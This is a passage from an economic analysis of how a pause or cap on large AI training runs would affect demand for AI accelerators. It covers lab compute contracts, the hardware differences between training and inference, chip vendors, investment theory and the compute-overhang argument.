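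The laboratories' contracts are more informative. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, almost 80% more than the company would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. About half of the total is due before 2031. OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026.

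How much of this a pause could undo depends on the contract.

- Some rentals are easy to leave. Under agreements from May 2026, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Leaving would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion in remaining rent, compared with about $45 billion over the full term. Later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports.

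- Short-term rentals expire by themselves. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing this way in the third quarter, about half of its bill. It "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year deals, in the company's words, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes. A laboratory that lost its large runs would probably give up this capacity first.

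- Other cloud contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic does not use. Cutting back would save the laboratory little, so it has every reason to find lawful work for the chips.

- Chip leases are harder still to escape. Anthropic has signed five-year leases worth $125.2 billion for chips in data centres that partners will run on its behalf. Broadcom is lending up to $42 billion towards the rent at 9% interest, which compounds instead of falling due in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Idle chips would not stop the debt from growing.

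Moving work between chips seems easier than leaving a contract. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds, although whether a chip suits a job depends partly on engineering. One laboratory's data centre can also be rented to another. In 2026, SpaceX rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s that SpaceX had been using for its own AI work, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. However, chips were scarce at the time, and there was no restriction on what Anthropic could train.

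When a laboratory cancels a rental, the cloud company keeps the chips and looks for another customer. Nvidia loses a sale only if the cloud company then orders fewer new chips. Cancellation clauses are therefore better evidence of who would bear the loss than of how far chip sales would fall.

### An exposure formula

Three quantities determine how far demand for accelerators would fall. Let s be the share of accelerator spending meant for large runs, b the part of that share the rule forbids, and r the part of the forbidden work that permitted work replaces. Then

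fall in demand = s × b × (1 − r).

The first quantity, s, is the laboratories' share of new accelerators, multiplied by the share of their computing that goes to research, multiplied by the share of that research that depends on large runs. The estimates above give ranges for the first two shares. The third could be as low as 10%, if only the final runs count, or as high as 100%, if a laboratory does all its research in order to train larger models. The middle value of 50% is an assumption, as are the values of b and r.

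| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' share of new accelerators | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Research share of their computing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Part of research that depends on large runs | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| s (product of the three rows above) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| b, part that the rule forbids | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| r, part that permitted work replaces | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fall in demand | 0.1% | 5.6% | 26% |

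Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in its latest quarter. If its customers resembled the market as a whole, demand would be about $6 billion a quarter lower in the middle case and about $28 billion lower in the high case.

The high case describes a halt to all training that leaves labs with few other uses for their chips. The low case is closer to a loss limit that still allows reinforcement learning. Under a cap at 10^26 FLOP, which most of the 2026 Claude models would have complied with, b could be even smaller.

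Most of the spread comes from two inputs, s and r. If all research depends on large runs, s is about 0.3, and the middle values of b and r give a fall of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 12%. If only final runs count, the fall is about 1%. In the middle case, lowering r from 0.9 to 0.2 increases the fall from about 1% to 9%. Better data on laboratory budgets would help narrow the range for s, but r depends on how customers would behave under a rule that nobody has tried.

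### The queue for chips

Lower demand may not reduce shipments if buyers are already ordering more chips than factories can supply. Suppose, for illustration, that orders exceed supply by 20%. If demand then falls by 5.6%, orders are still 1.2 × 0.944 = 1.13 times supply, and vendors ship as many chips as before. Shipments fall only if demand falls by more than a sixth. In the high case, demand falls by 26%, which reduces orders to 1.2 × 0.74 = 0.89 times supply, so shipments eventually fall by 11%.

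TSMC and the memory makers cannot meet current demand, and Nvidia has reserved packaging capacity years ahead. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A cancelled GPU order frees foundry, memory and packaging capacity that another chip designer may be waiting for, so a pause could reduce Nvidia's sales while TSMC and the memory makers stayed fully booked.

Rental prices for AI chips would probably fall before chip orders did. If a laboratory gave up its short-term rentals, more chips would be available to rent, and cloud companies would have to charge less for them. Lower rents would make the next order of chips less profitable.

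The queue also might not last. Buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need, which makes the excess demand look larger than it is. Supply can also grow quickly. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. That is more than OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If supply caught up with demand during a long pause, later cuts in demand would reduce shipments almost one for one.

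### Would inference absorb the difference?

If inference could use every chip that a pause freed, r would be 1 and demand for chips would not fall. Recent growth in demand for inference makes this plausible. Epoch AI reported in June that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $80 billion in the first ten months of 2026.

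If a laboratory, like Anthropic, uses 30 of every 100 chips for customers and 70 for research, a pause with the middle values above would forbid the work that 28 of them do (70 × 0.5 × 0.8). If all 28 moved to inference, the laboratory could immediately serve 1.9 times as many tokens (58/30). New chips would also keep arriving, and if they raised capacity 3.5-fold over the year, the laboratory would end the year with about 6.8 times its original inference capacity.

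Demand that grew tenfold would use all of this. But suppose demand grew only as fast as Anthropic's revenue did in the third quarter, by 47%, which compounds to about 4.7-fold a year. The laboratory would then have more capacity than its customers wanted, unless it had turned many customers away beforehand. A halt to all research would be harder to absorb: inference capacity would grow nearly twelvefold, more than even the tenfold estimate of demand. (Revenue is an imperfect stand-in for tokens, because token demand grows faster than revenue when prices fall.)

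Keeping chips busy is also not enough to justify buying more. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If a laboratory had to cut its prices by two-thirds to sell three times as many tokens, its chips would be busy but its revenue would not change. Chips that a company already owns or must pay for would probably be used at some price, but new orders depend on how much customers would pay for the extra tokens. In the formula, r should therefore be close to 1 for installed chips and lower for chips not yet ordered.

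The most serious objection is that demand for inference depends on better models. Demand grew tenfold while laboratories were releasing stronger models every few months, and Epoch AI attributes much of the 2026 surge to coding and to agents that carry out long tasks. Without new models, some customers might never find a use for AI that justified the cost. Sacra notes that companies move work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model is best. This switching shows that customers care about quality, but it is weaker evidence about total demand, because a pause that applied to every laboratory would leave customers with nothing better to switch to. Many businesses are still learning to use the models they have, so demand could keep growing for some time after the models stopped improving.

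The cost of computing is falling, but Axios reports that total spending has risen because usage has grown faster. If usage grew slowly during a pause, efficiency gains would let companies serve their customers with fewer chips.

Investors have lent and promised money because they expect growth. Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data-centre plans, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets, Rijo reports. Anthropic's customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases by the end of September, and many can leave at short notice. A pause that slowed revenue growth could therefore reduce the money available for chips even if every existing chip remained in use. To leave some margin, Anthropic plans its capacity around a pessimistic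 demand forecast, near the 10th percentile, Amodei said in December 2025.

The value of r depends on how long the rule lasts. During a six-month pause, customers and lenders could still expect better models soon afterwards, so an r of 0.8 or 0.9 seems reasonable. A permanent cap would remove that expectation, and buyers would have to justify orders for 2028 and beyond by what the permitted models could earn. For those orders, an r of 0.5 could be too high.

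## Which accelerators can do which work

Most chips that train large models can also run them, so a pause on training would leave few of them idle for technical reasons. New orders could change more, because pretraining benefits from fast arithmetic and links across a whole data centre, while generating output depends mostly on memory. A buyer who expected to do only inference for years would choose different hardware. This is another reason to expect r, the share of forbidden work that permitted work replaces, to be higher for installed chips than for future orders.

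### Arithmetic intensity

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. Engineers describe a task by its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves from memory. By Nvidia's specifications, a B300 GPU can perform about 4.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second and move 8 × 10^12 bytes per second. Its balance point is therefore

4.5 × 10^15 / (8 × 10^12) ≈ 560 operations per byte.

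Below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits the speed and some of the arithmetic units sit idle. Faster memory would not help above that intensity, because arithmetic is then the limit.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each. To generate a token for one user, the chip reads every parameter and performs about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, so the intensity is only about two operations per byte. Reading the 100 GB takes 12.5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.04 milliseconds. The user gets at most 80 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

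Serving many users together wastes much less. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone in the batch, so N users raise the intensity to 2N operations per byte. With about 280 users, reading and arithmetic take equally long. In principle, each user still gets 80 tokens per second, and the chip produces about 22,500 in total. Tom's Hardware, covering an independent benchmark, also reports that operators get the most from each GPU by serving many clients at once.

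Memory capacity limits how far this can go. The chip also has to store data about each user's conversation and reread it for every new token. If the invented model needs 0.1 MB per token of conversation, a coding session of 100,000 tokens takes up 10 GB. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, so after loading the model it has room for 18 of these sessions. It then reads 280 GB to generate one new token for each user, and its total output drops to about 510 tokens per second.

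Operators see this effect in practice. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues studied one peak hour of production traffic at Microsoft. The average batch was 14 times larger on machines that served short prompts than on those that served long ones. Serving the two kinds of request on separate machines roughly halved the total number of GPUs needed. Savings like this would help a laboratory serve more customers during a pause but would also reduce its need for new chips.

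A model too large for one chip has to run on several, so its speed also depends on the links between them. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, cites measurements by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, of Nvidia's B200 running the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Each GPU produced 941 tokens per second in a standard eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a rack that links 72 GPUs.

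### Reading prompts and pretraining

Reading a prompt uses the same model but puts a very different load on the chip, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once. For a 10,000-token prompt, the B300 reads each parameter from memory once and uses it 10,000 times. The arithmetic takes 0.44 seconds, about 36 times as long as reading the parameters. Chips with fast arithmetic, including those bought for training, are therefore well suited to this part of inference.

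Reading prompts is a large part of the work of running AI agents. If a coding agent in one of the long sessions above reads 50,000 new tokens and writes 1,000, the B300 takes about 2.2 seconds for the reading and 1.9 seconds for the writing. Both figures assume peak speed and leave out some of the arithmetic that long prompts require. Even a company that did only inference would therefore still pay for chips that do arithmetic quickly.

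Pretraining also has a high intensity, because developers process millions of tokens at each step. It takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to correct the model. It needs several times as much memory as the model itself takes up, and developers spread this memory use over many chips.

Pretraining differs from inference mainly in the network it needs. A large cluster trains many copies of the model on different text and combines their corrections before the next step. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the invented model produces 200 GB of corrections per step. Copies that serve customers do not need to exchange anything. Pretraining therefore needs fast links between groups of chips, while inference mainly needs them within a group.

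### Reinforcement learning

RL combines the two kinds of work. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six. Generation thus accounts for a quarter of the operations, but it can take most of the time. If it runs at 5% of the chip's peak speed and training at 40%, the relative times are

- generation: 2 / 0.05 = 40
- training: 6 / 0.40 = 15

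Generation then takes 73% of the chip time. The two speeds are assumptions, and the share also depends on how many attempts the laboratory discards before training. With these numbers, RL takes 2.75 times as much chip time per operation as pretraining does at 40% of peak speed. Under a cap on operations, laboratories would therefore use more chip time if they spent their allowance on RL rather than pretraining.

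The generation part of RL resembles serving a model to customers, except that nobody is waiting for each answer, so a laboratory can use slower chips and larger batches. This has a limit, because the longest attempts can delay the next update to the model, and very slow chips would allow fewer updates in a month.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the chips that generate attempts do not need to be in the same cluster as the chips that train the model. They only need a new copy of the model from time to time, and sending a 100 GB copy over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link takes two seconds. A laboratory could use older GPUs or inference accelerators in another building for generation and keep a smaller cluster for training. One obstacle is that different chips round numbers differently, which can make RL less stable.

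### How the products compare

The table uses the vendors' specifications, which give upper limits rather than measured performance. The last column shows how many chips the vendor connects with its fastest links.

| Accelerator | Peak eight-bit speed (10^15 operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Balance point (operations per byte) | Chips in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
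| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 | 141 | 4.8 | 410 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 | 288 | 8 | 560 | 8 or 72 |
| AMD MI355X | 5.0 | 288 | 8 | 630 | 8 |
| Google TPUv7 | 4.6 | 192 | 7.4 | 620 | up to 9,216 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 144 | 4.9 | 510 | up to 144 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 1.2 | 0.5 | 150 | 8 | 256 |

The GPUs, the TPU and Trainium have similar balance points, so a switch from training to inference would not make any of them useless. The TPU differs most from the others in the size of its groups. A pod of 9,216 TPUs suits a very large training run, but Google can also divide it into smaller slices to serve customers.

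The LPU keeps its data in a small amount of very fast memory on the chip itself and has no HBM. It would take at least 200 LPUs to hold the invented model, which fits on one B300, but they could generate each user's tokens much faster. LPUs have little room for the additional data that training requires. Nvidia took over Groq, which created the LPU, in a $20 billion deal, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*.

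Cerebras also avoids HBM. It makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 21,000 TB per second of memory bandwidth and 44 GB of memory, so three chips could hold the invented model. Cerebras also sells its systems for training, but OpenAI uses them for inference, as Peake notes.

Operators could use these designs alongside GPUs during a pause, as well as in place of them. For example, GPUs can process the prompts while LPUs generate the output. GPUs freed from training by a pause could take on the prompt processing, which might increase demand for LPUs.

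### Old chips and new ones

Companies already move chips from training to inference as the chips age. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release, and the chips remained in wide use afterwards. A pause would lead companies to move chips to inference sooner.

A pause or cap could also give buyers less reason to upgrade. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that the H200 offers about 70% of the newer B300's arithmetic speed per dollar but similar memory bandwidth per dollar. A company that only ran models to generate output might therefore keep its H200s longer than one that also trained large models.

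But the comparison depends heavily on the workload. Nvidia has advertised a 30-fold gain in inference over the H200 for its Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. IFP calculates that, after adjusting for price and favourable assumptions, the gain is close to zero for many workloads and up to fivefold for those that suit Blackwell best. Some of that advantage comes from large linked racks, as the B200 measurements also suggest.

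Newer chips have improved more for inference than their arithmetic speed suggests. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the total capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their eight-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has the same amount of memory as the B300 but moves data at about 22 TB per second instead of 8. Chip designers were thus already building for inference, even without a rule restricting training. A company with many agents to run would still have good reason to buy Rubin during a pause.

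### Shipments

Shipment estimates usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak eight-bit speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, counts one TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s. The measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

Voronoi's *Ranked* gives figures for the fourth quarter of 2025. Leaving out Huawei, whose chips go mainly to Chinese buyers, they are:

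| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 68% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |

Merchant GPUs made up about 73% of the computing power shipped, and custom accelerators about 27%. Some of the Nvidia chips may have gone to China.

Google's TPU numbers have risen sharply since then. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The average chip was also about a fifth more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled. The 800,000 chips shipped in the third quarter averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, slightly more than a TPUv7, which suggests that some belonged to a newer generation.

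This does not yet show that TPUs are displacing GPUs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate that would double it in nine months. TPU shipments also roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so Google's share could still be about 22%.

There is no comparable estimate for inference accelerators, since Epoch AI's sales data covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Counting units would be misleading because it would overstate how LPUs compare with TPUs. TrendForce expected several hundred thousand LPUs for 2026, but 500,000 LPUs would have 250 TB of memory in total, as much as 870 B300s.

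### Software and porting

Moving a model to another vendor's chip takes engineering work. Engineers write kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication, and tune them for each chip design. They also decide how to divide the model among the chips. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* tells customers that disappointing results on a new chip may mean they need to rework the kernels, the way the model is divided, or both.

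Software can greatly change how much work a chip does. In February 2026, AMD's MI355X ran the Chinese model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per GPU, according to Wing. By May, after three changes to an open-source program, the same GPU produced 3,660. The poor fit between software and chip in February was probably an extreme case, but a company that had switched to AMD that month would have needed 19 GPUs to do the work that one did in May.

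Published benchmarks are therefore only a rough guide to the performance a buyer would get. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced an independent benchmark because AI software changes so often. The benchmark is now called InferenceX and also tests long coding sessions with agents (SemiAnalysis, *About InferenceX*). MLPerf, an older set of tests run by an industry consortium, accepts results from the vendors themselves. Its September 2026 inference round included Vera Rubin for the first time and an AMD system with 512 MI355X chips (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*). AMD's result is weak evidence of how well those chips would train one large model, because 512 chips can serve customers in many separate groups.

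Whether porting is worthwhile depends mostly on how many chips an organization uses. Suppose porting takes 50 engineers six months, at $1 million a year each, for a total of $25 million. A laboratory that rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays about $1.75 billion a year, so it would recover the cost within a year if the new chips were 1.5% cheaper to use. A company that rents 100 chips pays about $1.75 million a year and could not justify the same project.

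The largest laboratories can therefore switch, and Anthropic already uses chips from several vendors. Smaller companies would rather rent GPUs that already run their software. If a pause forced a cloud company to find new customers, the company would probably find them more easily for Nvidia GPUs than for TPUs or Trainium.

Inference is also easier than training to move to a new chip. It uses only the prediction half of the calculation, and engineers can test the chip on a small share of traffic before relying on it. In training, a subtle error can spoil weeks of work. A long limit on training would therefore weaken one of laboratories' reasons for staying with Nvidia.

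### Prices

Much of the price gap between Google's custom TPU chips and Nvidia's H100 is Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the cost of a TPU v6e from late 2024 at about $4,100 and an H100 at $25,000, although the TPU has 93% of the H100's peak speed. The TPU figure is what Google pays its suppliers, whereas the H100 figure is Nvidia's selling price. At a gross margin of 75%, an H100 would cost Nvidia about $6,250 to make, which would shrink the TPU's advantage in peak speed per dollar from nearly sixfold to about 1.4-fold.

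Nvidia could therefore cut its prices sharply to keep customers who wanted chips only for inference. Competition may already be pushing its prices down. SemiAnalysis argued in its analysis of the TPUv7 that buyers benefit from TPUs "even before turning one on", presumably because having an alternative helps them negotiate. During a pause, the market could adjust partly through lower prices for the same GPUs, which would reduce Nvidia's revenue without changing the number of chips it sold.

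### Contracts and shared suppliers

Laboratories have already signed up for large numbers of custom chips, whatever happens to training.

- Anthropic had about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs when it filed its S-1, Parekh reports, or about 44% of its total. In the same week, OpenAI announced plans to buy TPUs and Oracle to rent them out.

- OpenAI's contract with Broadcom covers 1.3 gigawatts of its own chips in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Meta expects to deploy three gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2028.

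- AMD has commitments of six gigawatts each from OpenAI and Meta, as Peake notes.

These contracts make it harder to change plans in either direction. A laboratory that wanted more inference accelerators would still have to take the TPUs or GPUs it had promised to buy. Lenders would also have a say in any change, because Broadcom has arranged outside finance for more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

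Even buyers who could switch accelerators would often pay for the same components. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three: advanced wafers from TSMC, the packaging that joins processor and memory, and HBM. Rival designs need all three, so TSMC and the memory makers would lose little revenue if a buyer switched from GPUs to TPUs. The buyer would also still have to wait for these suppliers to provide the parts.

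Memory makers have more at stake in the choice between designs. A shift to GPUs with more memory would increase their sales per chip, while a shift to LPUs or Cerebras wafers would reduce demand for HBM.

### Which spending would move

If the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example were all B300s in racks of 72, the laboratory could move the installed third to inference almost unchanged, since each rack can run one or more copies of a model by itself. For the third still on order, it might ask for systems with more memory bandwidth, such as Rubin, or take some LPUs to work alongside its GPUs. Nvidia sells all of these, so it would keep the customer in much of the substitution.

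The laboratory could make its largest cuts in the unfinished building by keeping the chips but ordering a much smaller network. This building's share, a third of the chips, would fill about 460 racks. Nvidia connects the GPUs within a rack with copper cable, but the links between racks and buildings are mostly optical. The racks would have to exchange corrections at every step of pretraining, but for inference they would need only enough network capacity to receive requests, load new models and occasionally pass a conversation from one rack to another.

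Optical links for very large clusters would therefore be the hardest to use elsewhere. Ordinary data centres could take some of the standard parts, but probably not as many of the highest-capacity links. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* describes networking as a growing constraint on large AI clusters, so networking suppliers have been expanding to meet demand that a training limit would remove. Broadcom, which sells both networking chips and custom accelerators, could make up some of the loss if buyers moved to custom chips for inference.

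RL would preserve part of this demand. In the earlier example of a loss limit, running models took 72 of every 100 chip-hours, and the other 28 required chips that could train. Under a complete halt to training, a laboratory could meet all its needs with inference hardware, so designs such as the LPU would gain more than under the loss limit.

The length of the pause matters more for the network than for the chips. A buyer who expected large runs to resume within a year might install the optical links anyway to have the cluster ready. One who expected a permanent cap would leave them out, and the racks could not be used for a very large run until links were added.

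## What economic models predict

A firm deciding whether to buy chips or build a factory during a pause has to guess how long the pause will last. Economists have studied how firms invest when they can wait for news, and how profits influence which technologies get researched. Supporters and critics of a pause in the AI risk debate also argue about the computing power that would accumulate during it. These ideas show which facts a forecast of chip sales would need, although nobody developed them for that purpose.

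### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard account of investments that a firm cannot undo. A firm that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it invests. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the theory to companies adopting AI and draws the usual conclusion that a firm that can wait should generally want more than a positive expected gain before it commits.

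Suppose a chip factory costs 100. Its owner expects it to be worth 130 if the government lifts a pause and 80 if the pause stays, and thinks the two equally likely. Building now gains, on average,

0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 80 − 100 = 5.

If the owner can learn the outcome by waiting a year, it will build only if the pause ends. It then gains 30 half the time and nothing otherwise. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth

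0.5 × 30 / 1.1 ≈ 13.6.

Waiting is better, even though building now would be profitable on average. The owner loses a little by receiving its profit a year later but avoids the risk of owning a factory worth 20 less than it cost. With these values, building now is profitable on average if the pause has at least a 40% chance of ending, but it is better than waiting only if the chance is above 88%. Investors could therefore hold back even if they were fairly confident that a pause would end.

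The government might also go a year without settling the question. If q is the chance that it settles the question in any given year, waiting is worth 15q / (q + 0.1). When q is 25%, this comes to 10.7, still about twice the gain from building now. Building now is better only when q is below 5%. An open-ended pause with occasional reviews could therefore delay factory construction for years.

In this model, the owner delays building to learn how long the pause will last. If everyone were sure the pause would end in a year, building now would gain 30 and waiting would gain 27.3, so the owner would build. If everyone were sure the rule was permanent, the factory would be worth 80 and nobody would build it.

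Chips age faster than factories and have more uses. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI and the world economy, assumes that computing hardware depreciates by about 30% a year. A chip that could only train large models would lose much of its value during a one-year pause, so buyers would postpone the purchase even if they knew the end date. But most accelerators can also run existing models for customers. Suppose a batch of chips costs 100 and would be worth 130 if the pause ended, like the factory, but 98 if it continued. Buying now would then gain 14 on average, slightly more than waiting. If the chips would be worth at least 100 either way, buyers have no reason to wait for news.

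The most useful number to measure is therefore an asset's value if the pause stayed in place. For chips, this value depends mainly on what customers would pay for inference. The 80 in the factory example may be too low for TSMC, because its production lines can also make chips for phones and cars.

The main objection to the model is that the opportunity may shrink or disappear while the owner waits. A rival may build first, or the shortage that made the factory attractive may end. If opening a year late reduced the good outcome from 130 to less than 111, the owner would do better to build at once. The risk from rivals is smaller for TSMC than for the three main makers of HBM. A chip buyer that waits may have to rejoin a 40-week queue. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a similar warning from Adner and Levinthal that a postponed decision is a real option only if the firm has a credible right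 to invest later. It also cites empirical evidence from Bloom and colleagues that uncertainty can make investment less responsive when changes are costly or irreversible.

A pause would also change when AI companies' customers invest. Later progress may make an AI system installed now out of date, which gives businesses a reason to wait or to run a small pilot first. A long pause would weaken that reason because the best models would stay the same, so some businesses might adopt AI sooner and use more inference. During a short pause, they might wait for the models that would follow it.

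Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors in AI laboratories will increase their spending in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking what each generation of products earns before paying for the next. During a training pause, they could learn what existing models earned but not whether larger ones would earn more, so they would have more reason to delay the next increase.

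### Where chip designers would direct their research

Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) models how profits steer research between two technologies. One influence is market size. A design costs the same however many chips use it, so designers prefer to improve chips that sell widely. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. A design cost of $1 billion (an invented figure) would come to $1,250 per chip at that volume, and $12,500 per chip if Broadcom sold a tenth as many.

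The other influence is relative price. If a rule makes training scarce, customers may pay more for each unit of it, and a chip that does it better becomes more profitable. In a simplified form of the model, the reward for improving training chips, compared with inference chips, is

relative reward = relative price × relative quantity.

The two move in opposite directions, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which has more effect. It measures how readily buyers replace one kind of work with the other. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of training makes buyers use about 2% less of it relative to inference. Writing T for the quantity of training and I for the quantity of inference, the relative price is then proportional to (T/I)^(−1/σ), so

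relative reward ∝ (T/I)^(1 − 1/σ).

Suppose a rule halves the ratio of training to inference. If σ is 2, the relative reward for improving training chips falls by about 29%, and research moves towards inference chips. If σ is 1, the relative reward stays the same. If σ is 0.5, it doubles, and research moves towards training chips because the remaining training has become so much more valuable.

However, higher prices affect chip design only if the extra money reaches the designer, and under a cap on operations most of it would not. A faster chip finishes the permitted operations sooner but does not allow more of them, so laboratories would rather pay for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. The market for training chips would shrink, and research would move towards inference chips even if σ were low.

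A cap on the number of chips would make each permitted chip more valuable, so designers would have a stronger reason to make it powerful. If the cap applied to arithmetic speed instead, as in Barnett's hardware cap, designers would try to improve features it did not cover, such as memory and the links between chips.

There is some evidence on how well inference can replace training. *GATE* uses an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that 10 to 100 times as much inference on a task can make up for about a tenth as much training:

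performance = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m), with m between 1 and 2.

If laboratories cared only about reaching a given performance, this relation would make σ exactly 1, the value at which the two influences cancel. But the relation holds only over a few factors of ten. Beyond that, no amount of inference makes up for a model that is too small, and σ drops towards zero. The relation also leaves out the value of serving more customers with the same model. Under a cap on chip numbers, σ is the most important number to measure, because the direction of research could depend on it.

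Acemoglu's model is hard to apply here because training and inference chips are not separate technologies. Faster memory and smaller transistors help both. The model works best for features that only training or only inference needs, such as the optical links that join a whole data centre for pretraining. It also suits a lasting cap better than a short pause, because a six-month pause would end long before a chip design begun at the start of it was ready. Designers were already improving memory bandwidth faster than arithmetic, so a further shift towards inference during a pause would be weak evidence that the pause had caused it.

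### The overhang argument

Some critics fear that a pause would end with a sudden jump in AI capability, because laboratories would have far more computing power than when the pause began. This compute overhang argument has four premises.

1. A pause stops the largest training runs but lets companies go on buying chips.
2. Those chips can train large models as well as do the permitted work.
3. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause.
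4. When the pause ends, laboratories can use the accumulated computing power in one run, and choose to.

If all four hold, the first large run after the pause is much bigger than the last one before it. Developers and governments then have less time to notice and correct problems than if the runs had grown gradually.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses growth rates that show how much larger training runs could be after a pause. The computation used to train AI models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Better hardware increased the computation available per dollar by a factor of 1.4 a year, so spending must have grown by a factor of 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6 a year. If both trends continued through a two-year pause, laboratories could afford a run 5 × 5 = 25 times as large at the end as at the start. If only hardware improved, they could afford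 one 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2 times as large.

| During a two-year pause | Growth per year | Computing power at the end, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and hardware follow the 2010–2022 trend | 5 | 25 |
| Computing power grows as OpenAI's did until mid-2025 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Only hardware improves | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Hardware improves half as fast, and spending is level | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Nobody buys chips, and existing ones depreciate by 30% a year | 0.7 | 0.5 |

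The second row multiplies the growth in OpenAI's stock of computing, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2.2-fold a year in dollars, by the 1.4 from better hardware. Training runs had grown faster than the stock because laboratories were giving them a larger share of their chips. That share cannot exceed 100%, so 25 is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

The factor of 2 could be too low, even if spending stopped growing. It is based on the assumption that laboratories could afford the same total value of chips as before, but a company whose computing power has been growing quickly can keep adding to it on the same annual budget. For example, a company whose computing power tripled to 100 units in the year before the pause must have bought about 77 units that year, given 30% annual depreciation. If it spends the same amount in each of the next two years, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as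 much as the year before, it ends the pause with about 270 units, an overhang of almost threefold.

Better algorithms could add to the overhang without any chip purchases. Gundlach and colleagues assume that they bring a 2.8-fold gain a year, or nearly eightfold over two years. *GATE* notes that better software, unlike better hardware, improves every existing chip. Even if a laboratory bought no chips and lost half its computing power during a two-year pause, it could then train as if it had almost four times as much as before. A rule that also restricted research experiments would reduce this gain.

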